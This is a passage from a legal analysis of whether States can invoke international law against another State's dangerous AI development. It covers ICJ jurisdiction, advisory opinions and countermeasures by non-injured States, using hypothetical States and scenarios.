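The Court could call climate change an "urgent and existential threat" without choosing between rival experts because the participants in the climate proceedings agreed on the best available science. C would have to rely on much weaker evidence. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Opinio Juris reports that a majority of surveyed experts put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. These figures reflect opinions, not physical measurements like those of emissions and temperatures. They also concern AI in general, so they would not show how dangerous A's next system is.

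Disagreement about how likely an AI catastrophe is matters more for proving a breach than for deciding to whom A owes the duty. States can share an interest in preventing a harm without agreeing on its probability, as they do with genocide, although nobody can predict where the next one will occur. Still, the two questions are hard to separate in practice, because judges who doubted that AI could cause a worldwide catastrophe would be unlikely to find that every State has a legal interest in preventing one. The General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and its reports may give a future court firmer evidence.

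In another respect, AI would be easier to fit into the law than the climate is. The Court acknowledged that the risk to the climate comes from the sum of all emissions over time, not from any single activity. It accepted that the link between one State's breach and a particular harm is therefore more tenuous than with local pollution, and that several States may share responsibility. In version 1, the danger comes from one laboratory that only A can license, inspect or shut down, so A could not answer C by arguing that its contribution was small.

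States could strengthen C's case before there is a treaty or scientists agree on a figure. The General Assembly recognised climate change as "a common concern of mankind" in December 1988, four years before governments adopted the first climate treaty. The Paris Agreement later used the phrase, with "humankind" in place of "mankind", and the ICJ relied on it in 2025 when it held that each party owes its obligations under the climate treaties to all the others. A resolution that applied the same words to loss of control over AI would not bind A, but it would be evidence from governments themselves of a common interest, which C now has to infer largely from speeches and declarations about AI in general.

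## Whether any court could hear the claim

Even if the ICJ agreed that A owes the duty of prevention to all States, C could not sue A there without A's consent. Standing would entitle C to bring the claim, but the Court would also need jurisdiction, the power to decide it, which under its Statute always depends on the consent of the States in the case. Belgium and The Gambia could sue because the torture and genocide conventions contain clauses that allow disputes to be brought before the Court. State immunity also generally prevents C's own courts from judging how another government regulates its industry.

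### Consent in East Timor and Armed Activities

The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *East Timor (Portugal v. Australia)* (1995). In 1975 Indonesian forces occupied East Timor, which was then under Portuguese administration. In 1989 Australia and Indonesia agreed to exploit part of the seabed between East Timor and Australia, and Portugal sued Australia for violating the East Timorese people's right to self-determination. Portugal and Australia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, but Indonesia had not, and the Court could not judge Australia without deciding whether Indonesia's presence in East Timor was lawful.

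Portugal replied that the right had an erga omnes character, so Australia had to respect it whatever Indonesia did. The International Court of Justice agreed that the right had this character, but held by fourteen votes to two that it could not decide the case. It said that the erga omnes character of a norm and the rule of consent "are two different things".

The ruling would also make it hard for C to reach A through another defendant. Suppose State D sells A the chips for its laboratory, and D accepts the Court's jurisdiction but A does not. If C accused D of helping A to break international law, the Court would first have to decide whether A had broken it. C would do better to accuse D of breaching its own duty, for example by failing to supervise a datacentre on D's territory where the laboratory trains its models. The Court may hear a case that merely affects an absent State's interests,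 as it did when Nauru sued Australia over phosphate lands, although a ruling might have affected New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

In *Armed Activities* (2006), the International Court of Justice held that it needs a State's consent to hear a case even when the claim involves a peremptory norm. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had sued Rwanda, partly under the Genocide Convention, which Rwanda had joined with a reservation excluding the Court's jurisdiction. The Congo argued that the reservation was void because the prohibition of genocide is peremptory. The Court agreed that it is peremptory, but found that no peremptory norm requires a State to let the Court decide a dispute about genocide. It dismissed the case by fifteen votes to two. An accusation of carelessness with AI is less grave than one of genocide, so it cannot replace consent either.

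The International Court of Justice added that States remain responsible for their unlawful acts whether or not they have accepted its jurisdiction. A's refusal to appear in court would therefore not excuse its breach, and C could still present its claim to A directly.

### Which States have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance

Under Article 36(2) of the Statute, often called the optional clause, a State may declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with any other State that has done the same. Iceland became the 75th State with such a declaration in February 2026 (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). That is about 39% of the UN's 193 members.

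Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The UN Treaty Collection's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists the United States and France as States whose declarations have ended, and does not list China. France withdrew in 1974, while the *Nuclear Tests* cases were pending. The United States announced its withdrawal in October 1985, during Nicaragua's case over the contras. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the case had raised concerns about American security interests and the use of the Court for political purposes.

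The lack of an American declaration would limit even a State with a clear injury. Australia has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, but it could sue the United States over the Medicare break-in only if a treaty clause covered the dispute or the United States agreed to the case.

The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, still has a declaration. Its present text, reproduced in Verdragenbank's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, dates from February 2017 and contains several exceptions that would affect C:

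- **Commonwealth States.** The declaration excludes disputes with any country that is or has been a member of the Commonwealth. Vanuatu, which led the climate request, and The Gambia could not use it.
- **New declarations.** If C had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction before, it would have to do so and then wait twelve months.
- **Notice.** C would have to notify the United Kingdom of its claim in writing, and of its intention to go to court, at least six months before suing.
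- **Nuclear weapons.** The declaration excludes any dispute "connected with or related to" them, unless the other four nuclear-weapon States under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also consented and are parties to the case.

The nuclear exception could apply to a claim about AI. To bring its case closer to existing environmental law, C might argue that much of the 2% risk comes from a nuclear war that an AI system provokes. The United Kingdom could then reply that the dispute relates to nuclear weapons. C would avoid this objection by relying on engineered disease or loss of control, but the legal basis for its claim would then be less certain.

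Because acceptance is reciprocal, a defendant may rely on the exceptions in C's declaration as well as those in its own. Poland, Romania and Slovakia exclude disputes about environmental protection, according to Verdragenbank. If one of them sued the United Kingdom and relied on the climate opinion, the United Kingdom could argue that the dispute was environmental and therefore outside the Court's jurisdiction.

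A defendant may also change its declaration before the case begins. Three days before Nicaragua sued in 1984, the United States tried to exclude disputes with Central American States, but the Court held it to the six months' notice that its own declaration required. The British declaration allows amendments to take effect immediately. If C gave the required six months' notice of a claim about AI, the United Kingdom could use that time to add an exception for AI.

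### Treaty clauses and special agreement

Without a declaration, C could look for a treaty that already gives a court jurisdiction over A. The treaties closest to the danger are of little use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction, and complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention go to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France each have a veto. The Genocide Convention has such a clause, but genocide requires intent, not just carelessness in a laboratory, and the United States and China have both made reservations to the clause.

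Human rights treaties give C more ways to bring a claim, at least in Europe. Any party to the European Convention on Human Rights may sue another in the European Court of Human Rights, so C could sue the United Kingdom or France there if it were a party itself. It would have to show that a 2% risk was specific and imminent enough to engage the right to life, a test that the neighbours of the Swiss power station in *Balmer-Schafroth* failed. Against the United States, C could use the complaints procedure of the UN Human Rights Committee, which the United States accepted when it joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. C would have to accept the procedure too, and the committee could only help the two governments to settle and then report on the result.

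| State | General acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction | Another body that might hear a claim in version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None since 1986 | UN Human Rights Committee, without binding powers |
| China | None | No obvious one |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with the 2017 exceptions | European Court of Human Rights, if C is a party to the European Convention |
| France | None since 1974 | European Court of Human Rights, on the same condition |

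In version 3, the drafters could put a jurisdiction clause in the AI treaty itself, but its wording would matter. In *Armed Activities*, the Congo also relied on a 1971 convention on the safety of civil aviation. Its clause required the parties to try negotiation and then arbitration before going to the Court, and to wait six months if they could not agree on how to organise the arbitration. The Congo failed because it had not shown that it proposed arbitration to Rwanda. An AI treaty with the same clause might leave C waiting until an illegal training run was over. A better clause would let any party apply to the Court after a few weeks, and would forbid reservations that exclude the Court's jurisdiction.

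A and C could also submit their dispute to the ICJ by special agreement after it arose. C could even file first and invite A to consent afterwards, a practice known as *forum prorogatum*. France accepted a case from Djibouti this way in 2006. *Article 36* (Tomuschat 2019), a commentary on that provision of the Statute, discusses both routes. A has little reason to consent if it expects to lose. It might be more willing if B were threatening to sabotage the laboratory and a ruling that A had taken proper care would make sabotage harder to justify.

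### The Marshall Islands cases

The disarmament cases of April 2014 are the nearest precedent for C's claim. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed States. It relied on a duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith, which the ICJ had recognised unanimously in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons.

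Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The Marshall Islands invited the other six States, including the United States, China and France, to consent, but none did. It had prepared for the litigation by making its own declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in April 2013, a year before it sued.

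The Court dismissed these cases on 5 October 2016 because it found that no dispute existed when they were filed. The vote was nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the case against the United Kingdom, the judges split eight to eight, and President Ronny Abraham decided it with his casting vote.

The majority required evidence that each defendant was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on a speech it gave two months before it sued, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that the United Kingdom did not attend. In the speech, it said that States with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The majority found this too general because it did not identify what any particular defendant had done wrong.

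This was stricter than *East Timor*, where the Court found that a dispute existed because Portugal had made complaints that Australia denied. Crawford, the former rapporteur and by then a judge of the Court, dissented. He thought the law did not require proof of the defendant's awareness, and that a disagreement among many States could become a dispute between two of them. His view suits worldwide dangers better, because governments usually discuss them in large meetings and rarely send separate complaints to each State involved. But C would have to satisfy the majority's test.

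Another judge, Peter Tomka, believed that there was a dispute but that the Court could not assess one nuclear power's conduct without the others before it. A might similarly argue that nobody can judge its laboratory without also judging B's. This argument would be less convincing for AI because A can license and inspect its own laboratory whatever B does, while disarmament talks need several participants.

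The litigation also made the Court less accessible. In *International Court of Justice*, a written statement to Parliament, the British minister Duncan (2017) links the new declaration to the Marshall Islands case. According to the magazine Inside Story, he said that Britain's conduct on nuclear disarmament could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation". BASIC, a disarmament research group, objects in *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* that the exception would cover even a British nuclear attack on a State without such weapons. This experience gives some support to Urs's fear that broad standing will make governments less willing to accept the Court's jurisdiction.

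### How C should protest before it sues

After the Marshall Islands cases, C could not rely on a speech about reckless governments at an AI summit to establish a dispute with A. In its letter to A's government, C should name the duty, the breach, the laboratory and the planned training run, state what A must do, such as suspend the run until it has assessed the risk, and set a date for a reply. If A rejects the complaint, the two States have a dispute. If A stays silent, C can argue that a claim this specific called for a response, as the Court accepted in The Gambia's case.

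C should complete this exchange before it files, because the majority in 2016 would not let statements made during the proceedings create a dispute that had not existed before. If several States want to sue, each should send its own letter. If A hosts several dangerous laboratories, C should describe A's failure to supervise each of them, since a complaint about the AI industry as a whole might again be too general.

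C would have to balance this against the need for speed. The Court could not issue even an interim order until C had filed its case, and it would need at least an apparent basis for jurisdiction. If A is the United Kingdom, C's letter would also have to announce its intention to sue, and the training run might finish before the six months' notice expired.

### An advisory opinion on AI

The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without A's consent. The UN Charter lets it ask about any legal question, and no State can veto the request. The Assembly adopted the climate request by consensus, as UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* (2023) reported, but it does not need consensus. In December 2024 it requested an opinion on Israel's obligations towards the United Nations by 137 votes to 12, with the United States against, according to Human Rights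 Voices' *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024).

The General Assembly has already adopted a resolution on AI, in March 2024, and the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, spoke of the international community's responsibility to govern the technology (UN News (2024)). Having a specialised UN agency request an advisory opinion would be riskier. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons because the question fell outside that agency's work, but it answered a similar one from the General Assembly the same day.

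No government appears to have proposed an advisory opinion on AI. A request could read:

> What obligations do States have under international law to prevent artificial intelligence systems developed under their jurisdiction or control from causing catastrophic harm to other States? To which States do they owe those obligations, and may those States invoke a breach before harm occurs?

The first question does not mention the environment, so the Court would have to consider whether the duty of prevention extends beyond it. Answering the second could settle C's main difficulties in version 1, namely whether A owes the duty to every State and whether exposing them to a risk is enough to breach it. The Court might still answer only in part, as it did when it left open which States are specially affected by climate change.

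An advisory opinion would not determine whether A's laboratory carried a 2% risk or whether A had supervised it properly, and it could not order A to stop the run. The judges may also leave legal questions open. In the opinion on nuclear weapons, they could not decide whether a State may use such weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival is at stake. They split seven to seven on that conclusion, and it passed on the President's casting vote. The Marshall Islands later tried and failed to enforce the unanimous part of the opinion, which concerned negotiating disarmament.

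Governments would also disagree about how to act on the answer. In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution following up on the climate opinion. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* reports that the resolution is not binding and that one delegate called the Court's approach an overreach into State sovereignty. A could raise the same objection to an opinion on AI, though its domestic courts and legislators might still take it seriously.

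Asking for an opinion would also be risky for C, because the Court might hold that the duty of prevention covers only environmental or physical harm, and A could then cite the opinion against every later claim. The climate opinion took almost 28 months from the Assembly's request, while the Court answered the December 2024 request in about ten months. C would therefore need to ask well before it expected a dangerous training run, when the scientific evidence would still be weak.

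## Whether non-injured States may take countermeasures

If A does not accept any court's jurisdiction, other governments may look for ways to put pressure on it themselves. The distinction between injured and non-injured States matters most here. Both may demand that A end a breach, but Article 49 of the ILC Articles allows only an injured State to take countermeasures, which means suspending performance of one of its own duties towards A until A complies. For States that may act only under Article 48, Article 54 preserves the right to take "lawful measures" and leaves open whether these include countermeasures.

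### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

Any State may respond with retorsion, which is an unfriendly but lawful act. The International Law Commission gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contacts and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. B could stop selling chips to A, or end a joint research programme, as soon as it heard about the laboratory. It would not have to prove a breach or an injury, as long as no treaty required it to continue. Dias (2024) points out that many of the responses open to States do not violate international law.

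Whether an act is retorsion depends on what the two States have promised each other. A ban on chip exports is lawful if B has no trade agreement with A, but it may break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules if both are members, unless an exception applies, such as the one for national security. B needs the law of countermeasures only for acts that would otherwise violate A's rights, such as stopping flights that an air treaty guarantees or interfering with a training run on A's territory.

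Even an injured State must meet strict conditions before it takes countermeasures. The countermeasure must respond to an actual breach by the State it targets, and must aim to make that State comply, not to punish it. It must also be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured State must first call on the wrongdoer to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It must end the countermeasure once the wrongdoer has complied.

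A State that takes countermeasures also does so at its own risk. If B disrupts A's laboratory in the honest but mistaken belief that A has broken the law, B is responsible to A for the disruption. In a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France over air services, the tribunal remarked that each State establishes its legal situation for itself. According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal did not decide that an unjustified belief in a French breach would have been enough to justify countermeasures. The trigger that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, a rival's belief that a project is too dangerous, therefore does not meet the legal test.

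### The draft article that the Commission dropped

In 2000 the Commission had a draft of Article 54 that would have settled the matter. Its first paragraph would have let a State with a claim based on a collective duty take countermeasures at the request and on behalf of a State injured by the same breach. Its second would have let any State take them after a serious breach of an essential obligation to the international community, in the interest of those the obligation protected. Crawford, then the rapporteur, thought States with a legitimate interest in such duties needed some means short of force to secure compliance.

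About 35 governments commented on the idea in the General Assembly's legal committee. Six spoke in favour, thirteen spoke against, ten urged caution, and the rest were hard to classify. China feared a new pretext for power politics, and Japan thought the risk of abuse outweighed the benefits. Russia objected that countermeasures at the request of any injured State would let the big powers act as international policemen. Spain, Chile and Costa Rica accepted the proposal. The United Kingdom suggested a clause that would leave the question open, and the United States supported it, although both had taken the kind of measures the draft might have justified.

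Tams later argued that the Commission had misread the debate and that most governments would have accepted the draft. But supporters were a majority only if one includes the cautious governments. Several of these wanted safeguards that the draft did not contain, so their comments are better evidence that they were willing to negotiate than that they agreed on a rule.

The Commission replaced the draft with the present Article 54. In its commentary chapter *Countermeasures*, it explained that it wrote "lawful measures" rather than "countermeasures" so as not to prejudice any position on what non-injured States may do. The Lieber Institute's *The Emergence of Collective Countermeasures* describes this as an explicit refusal to authorise or prohibit countermeasures by those States. In a dispute, however, this silence would disadvantage B more than A, because B would have broken a duty to A and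 would need a justification that Article 54 does not supply.

The Commission also reviewed what States had done by 2001. In 1978 the United States banned trade with Uganda, whose government it accused of genocide. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, several Western governments suspended the landing rights of the Polish and Soviet airlines without following the procedures in their air treaties. In 1998 the United Kingdom stopped Yugoslav flights because of the crisis in Kosovo, without giving the year's notice its treaty required.

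Such cases are difficult evidence because governments did not always justify their actions as countermeasures. The British government said that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice on "moral and political grounds", which is not a claim that the law of countermeasures allowed the ban. Other governments relied on a different legal rule. The Netherlands, for example, cited a fundamental change of circumstances when it suspended an aid treaty with Suriname in 1982 because of human rights abuses there. The Commission concluded that the practice was sparse and involved few States, and that non-injured States had no clearly recognised right to take countermeasures.

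### The practice since 2001

Dawidowicz (2015), in *Third-party countermeasures*, called the concept controversial, but he has become the leading advocate of the view that customary law permits such countermeasures. Dawidowicz (2017), in *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice*, contends that by 2001 State practice already went far beyond the Commission's examples, and that it has grown since. Governments have imposed measures on Zimbabwe, Belarus, Libya, Venezuela and Myanmar, among others, over abuses that mostly harmed those countries' own people.

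Dawidowicz records in *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* that after the Syrian government violently repressed protests in 2011, the Arab League suspended Syria, and Arab States adopted a flight ban, an asset freeze and a trade embargo. These measures and the sanctions that African States imposed on Burundi in 1996 count against the objection that only Western governments act in this way. Still, the United States, the European Union and their close partners account for most of the practice, and many developing countries regularly oppose unilateral sanctions at the United Nations.

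In the largest recent case, the G7 countries and the European Union immobilised the foreign reserves of Russia's central bank after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine was plainly an injured State, but most of the governments that froze the money were not, on the usual reading of Article 42. They were reacting to aggression, and the prohibition of aggression is the first example on the ICJ's 1970 list of duties owed to everyone.

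The freeze supports a right to take countermeasures only if it violated one of Russia's rights. Some lawyers believe that State immunity protects a central bank's property only against courts, so a government may freeze it by executive order. If they are right, the freeze was retorsion and needed no justification. Others believe that immunity applies whichever branch of government acts. A working paper of the Council of the EU accepts that some of the European measures were retorsion, while others may have breached duties owed to Russia and so needed a justification.

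Confiscating Russian State assets would have been a clearer test of whether non-injured States may take countermeasures. *War Reparations* (Hathaway, Mills and Poston, 2023) argues for using countermeasures to obtain reparations for Ukraine, and notes that the United States and Canada have passed laws permitting the seizure of these assets. But most of the money is in Belgium, and the European Union was reluctant to confiscate it. In May 2024 the EU decided to use the assets' profits instead, and in June the G7 agreed to raise about $50 billion for Ukraine, backed by those profits. Sceptics see this restraint as a sign that governments doubted their legal right to confiscate. It may also reflect fear that Russia would retaliate and investors would leave Europe. Confiscation is also hard to reverse, so even an injured State might have trouble justifying it as a countermeasure.

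The United States has reportedly tried to avoid this debate by presenting itself as injured, arguing that Ukraine's allies were specially affected because they had financed Ukraine's economy and army. B could likewise argue that A's negligence had forced it to spend heavily on protecting itself and its allies. A court should be wary of this argument, because it would let any wealthy State gain the right to take countermeasures by paying for another State's defence.

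The main dispute is about what governments believed they were doing. A customary rule requires both general practice and opinio juris, the conviction that the law requires or permits the conduct. Dawidowicz infers that conviction from the practice. Governments took measures that were unlawful on their face to enforce duties owed to everyone, and in his view that purpose amounts to relying on third-party countermeasures, even if nobody used the term.

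His critics answer that in *Nicaragua* the ICJ refused to attribute to States legal views that they had not expressed. Governments have also had good opportunities to claim that non-injured States may take countermeasures. When the Russian oil company Rosneft challenged European sanctions, the EU's Court of Justice upheld them under a security exception in an agreement with Russia. The United States likewise relied on a treaty's security exception when Iran sued it over sanctions at the ICJ. A government may have tactical reasons not to plead countermeasures, because doing so admits that the act would otherwise be unlawful. But governments may also have stayed silent because they believed that the measures were retorsion, or that they were unlawful but worth the risk. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about existing law.

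Whichever side is right, the existing practice differs from the AI case. It concerns invasion, apartheid, mass killing and political repression, and the target governments usually acted deliberately. In none of these examples were States responding to another State's careless tolerance of a dangerous technology. A customary right to react to aggression would therefore not automatically cover A's failure to license a laboratory.

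The 2025 climate opinion did not fill this gap, and Urs observes that its effect on unilateral countermeasures remains to be seen. B could argue that the Court would be unlikely to give every State a legal interest without a means of protecting it, but the Court described protection through claims rather than self-help.

### What governments have said about cyberspace

Governments have said more on this question in their statements on how international law applies to cyber operations. As Schack recounts, Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, started the debate in May 2019 by supporting countermeasures by States that are not directly injured. The French armed forces ministry took the opposite position in September. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) found signs of careful deliberation in the Estonian statement and argued that it should be taken at face value.

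| State | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | May 2019 | Non-injured States may take countermeasures to support the State directly affected |
| France | September 2019 | International law does not authorise collective countermeasures |
| Canada | 2022 | Too little practice and opinio juris to permit them, but other States may assist an injured State that asks |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Other States may take them over duties owed to everyone, or at the injured State's request |
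| Ireland | 2023 | Supports their permissibility |
| Netherlands | April 2024 | Accepts that it may take them in response to serious breaches of international law |

The Dutch position has changed most clearly. The Netherlands had earlier treated the question as unsettled, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine its advisory committee on international law recommended accepting countermeasures by non-injured States, and the government agreed. Its position extends beyond cyberspace. Italy and Poland have also expressed support, and New Zealand has been open to the idea without committing itself. China has drawn attention to the disagreement among States, while Denmark and, apparently, the United Kingdom have expressed doubts.

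These statements show movement towards acceptance, mostly in Europe, but they come from a small fraction of the UN's 193 members, and neither of the two leading AI powers has endorsed the right. Chatham House, a research institute in London, still describes the question as unsettled. A government that wanted to act against A in 2026 could cite respectable support but could not claim that the law was clear.

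### Helping an injured State that asks

Some of the statements, including Costa Rica's, combine two ideas. *Proxy Countermeasures in International Law*, a blog post by Miles Jackson and Federica Paddeu on EJIL: Talk!, separates them. When Russia attacked Ukraine, it broke a duty it owed to every State, so each State could at least claim to be enforcing its own legal interest. But if the wrongdoer owed the duty only to the injured State, a third State has no legal interest of its own to enforce and would be relying on the injured State's right.

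The break-in in version 2 raises this problem. A owed C alone a duty to respect or protect C's systems, so C may take countermeasures and B may not. But C has no AI industry and perhaps few cyber specialists, while B has plenty. C might therefore ask B for help, and the answer depends on what kind of help B gives:

- **Acting in C's place.** If B itself violates A's rights at C's request, B needs a justification of its own, and no established rule lets it borrow C's. Costa Rica's position would allow this, but it goes further than the draft that the Commission dropped in 2000. Under that draft, the helper still needed a claim based on a collective duty.
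- **Acting together.** If B and C carry out one operation jointly, the conduct is B's as well as C's. C may be justified while B is not.
- **Lending staff.** If B places a team entirely under C's direction and control, the team's conduct counts as C's alone. States rarely give up control so completely, and A would be suspicious if a powerful State claimed to have done so.
- **Giving advice or technical support.** This is the form of help that Canada accepts. C decides on the countermeasure and takes it, and B only assists.

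Supporters of the first option compare it with collective self-defence, in which a State may fight on behalf of a victim of armed attack that requests help. The comparison is weak because the UN Charter expressly recognises collective self-defence, while no treaty or settled custom does the same for countermeasures by non-injured States. The Commission noted that when a breach had a clear main victim, other States had acted at that State's request, as European governments did when they banned imports from Argentina after it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. But it considered the overall practice uncertain and did not treat these cases as proof of a rule.

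B has a better legal basis for assisting C's countermeasures than for taking its own. Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, a State is responsible if it knowingly helps another to commit a wrongful act. If C's countermeasure is lawful, B does not seem to be assisting a wrongful act. Chatham House also concludes that third States may help an injured State take its own countermeasures within certain limits, although they have no separate right to act in its support.

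There is a respectable argument against B helping the injured State. The law tolerates countermeasures as a necessary evil, and gives the right to take them to the injured State because of its particular connection with the breach. A parent may be entitled to save their own child rather than two strangers, but it does not follow that a passer-by may help them do so. If the injured State's right is equally personal, B should perhaps stay out. This argument is stronger against active participation than against giving legal advice or a briefing on A's conduct, and governments have given little public guidance on which kinds of help are allowed.

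B must still respect its own duties to A while it helps C. Suppose A and B have a treaty under which they exchange security information in confidence. If B passed A's information to C, it would directly break that treaty, and C's right to take countermeasures would not excuse B.

The European Union claims a special power to respond as a group when a foreign State uses economic pressure against one of its members. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows the Union to take countermeasures if necessary. Jackson and Paddeu (2025) examine this claim and how the law might best develop if the Union wishes to pursue it. Even if the claim succeeds, it would help C only if C were a member and A had used trade or investment to coerce it. Neither the break-in nor the 2% risk is economic coercion.

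### Applying the rules to the three versions

In version 1, B's safest course is retorsion. It may refuse to sell A chips, restrict research contacts and persuade other countries to do the same, within its treaty obligations. To go further and violate A's rights, B must defend four disputed claims: that the duty of prevention covers the danger from AI, that A has broken it, that A owes it to every State, and that non-injured States may take countermeasures. If B's lawyers gave each claim a 70% chance of success, and the four were independent, B would have only about a 24% chance of succeeding on all of them.

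B would also have to show that its response was proportionate. Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. A would say that B has suffered no injury, so any violation of A's rights is excessive. B would answer that a 2% chance of worldwide catastrophe is grave enough to justify a strong response. The test gives little help in choosing between these arguments because the Commission wrote it for injured States.

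C is in the same legal position as B in version 1. B cannot improve its position by asking C for help, because C is not injured either and has no right of its own to take countermeasures. The result would change if a court accepted that A owes the duty of prevention separately to each threatened State, because B and C could then both rely on Article 49.

In version 2, C may take countermeasures over the break-in if it can prove a breach by A and not merely misconduct by the laboratory. It could suspend a payment or other benefit it owes A under a treaty until A offers suitable redress. B may support C with retorsion, and probably with advice and technical assistance. B's help does not entitle C to do more, so stopping the dangerous training run would still be disproportionate to the break-in.

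In version 3, B and C may each take countermeasures as injured States if A exceeds the cap so far that it undermines the whole bargain. If A exceeds it by only 1%, their right to do so is as uncertain as in version 1.

If B answered A's violation with an oversized training run as a countermeasure, A's breach would excuse B only towards A. C could still complain about B's run unless B had suspended the treaty under Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention.

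The treaty's drafters could replace these rules with clearer ones. WTO members must obtain authorisation from the Dispute Settlement Body before they suspend trade concessions in response to a breach, and the EU treaties exclude unilateral countermeasures between members. An AI treaty could require its inspectors to find a breach before any party acted, and then allow every party, injured or not, to take listed measures. That would remove the uncertainty about which States may take countermeasures, but it would cause some delay.

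Some acts remain unlawful in all three versions, even for an injured State with a clear claim. Article 50 excludes the threat or use of force, so a State could not justify a missile strike on A's laboratory as a countermeasure against a breach of the duty of prevention. A countermeasure also may not violate fundamental human rights, for instance by cutting off a hospital's power, or infringe the inviolability of diplomats and embassies.

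A State may not direct countermeasures at a country that has done nothing wrong. If A's laboratory trains its system in a datacentre in State D, B's interference with the datacentre may violate D's sovereignty, and B could not use A's breach as a defence against D's complaint. To justify countermeasures against D, B would have to show that D had broken a duty of its own. This limit could matter a good deal because AI companies often rent computing power abroad.

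### Abuse by the powerful and duties that nobody enforces

The main objection to third-party countermeasures is that strong States will use them against weak ones. During the drafting of the ILC Articles, Tanzania called countermeasures in general a threat to small and weak States, and Greece thought they favoured the powerful. The ILC agreed that inequality between States makes abuse more likely. A State with a large economy can freeze billions of dollars or close a vital market, while one with a small economy may have no measure that would noticeably affect its target. If every State could respond to a breach, the combined effect might also be excessive even if each response was modest.

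State practice gives this objection some weight. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 141 States voted for a General Assembly resolution deploring the aggression, but only a minority imposed sanctions. Governments often sanction one violator but not another that is an ally. This selectivity suggests that a State's own interests influence which duties it enforces, although the original breach remains unlawful.

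AI makes the problem worse because B is A's competitor and gains from any delay to A's laboratory, even if the 2% estimate is wrong. A government that sanctions a distant dictator may gain little for itself. B would also be deciding whether A had broken the law, using evidence that B's own intelligence services had gathered and might refuse to publish. A could use the same right against B, whose laboratories may be equally dangerous, so each could disrupt the other while claiming to act for humanity.

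On the other side, a duty owed to everyone may achieve little if nobody can enforce it, and the two leading AI powers can block both a case at the ICJ and action by the Security Council. A collective right would also help small States, which could join a coalition or rely on a stronger State instead of facing A alone. Estonia, Ireland and Costa Rica are not great powers, yet they support the idea, which suggests that weaker countries do not all see it as a threat.

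This argument is strongest where the breach is grave and obvious. The Institut de Droit International's 2005 Kraków resolution set roughly that condition. It would let all States take non-forcible countermeasures after a widely acknowledged grave breach of a duty owed to everyone. A law on those terms would cover an invasion that 141 governments had condemned, but not version 1, because governments disagree about how dangerous AI is and no court has decided whether the duty applies to it.

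For now, the fear of abuse should outweigh the case for countermeasures in version 1. This has a real drawback, because it leaves C with only diplomacy and retorsion while the laboratory goes ahead. But retorsion can be powerful when the countries that make advanced chips act together, and it does not require one rival to judge another. Governments could also make a breach easier to acknowledge by agreeing on safety standards and having an independent body report violations. If that body found that A had ignored a serious danger, and most States accepted the finding, a coalition would have a far stronger case for countermeasures than B has on its own word.
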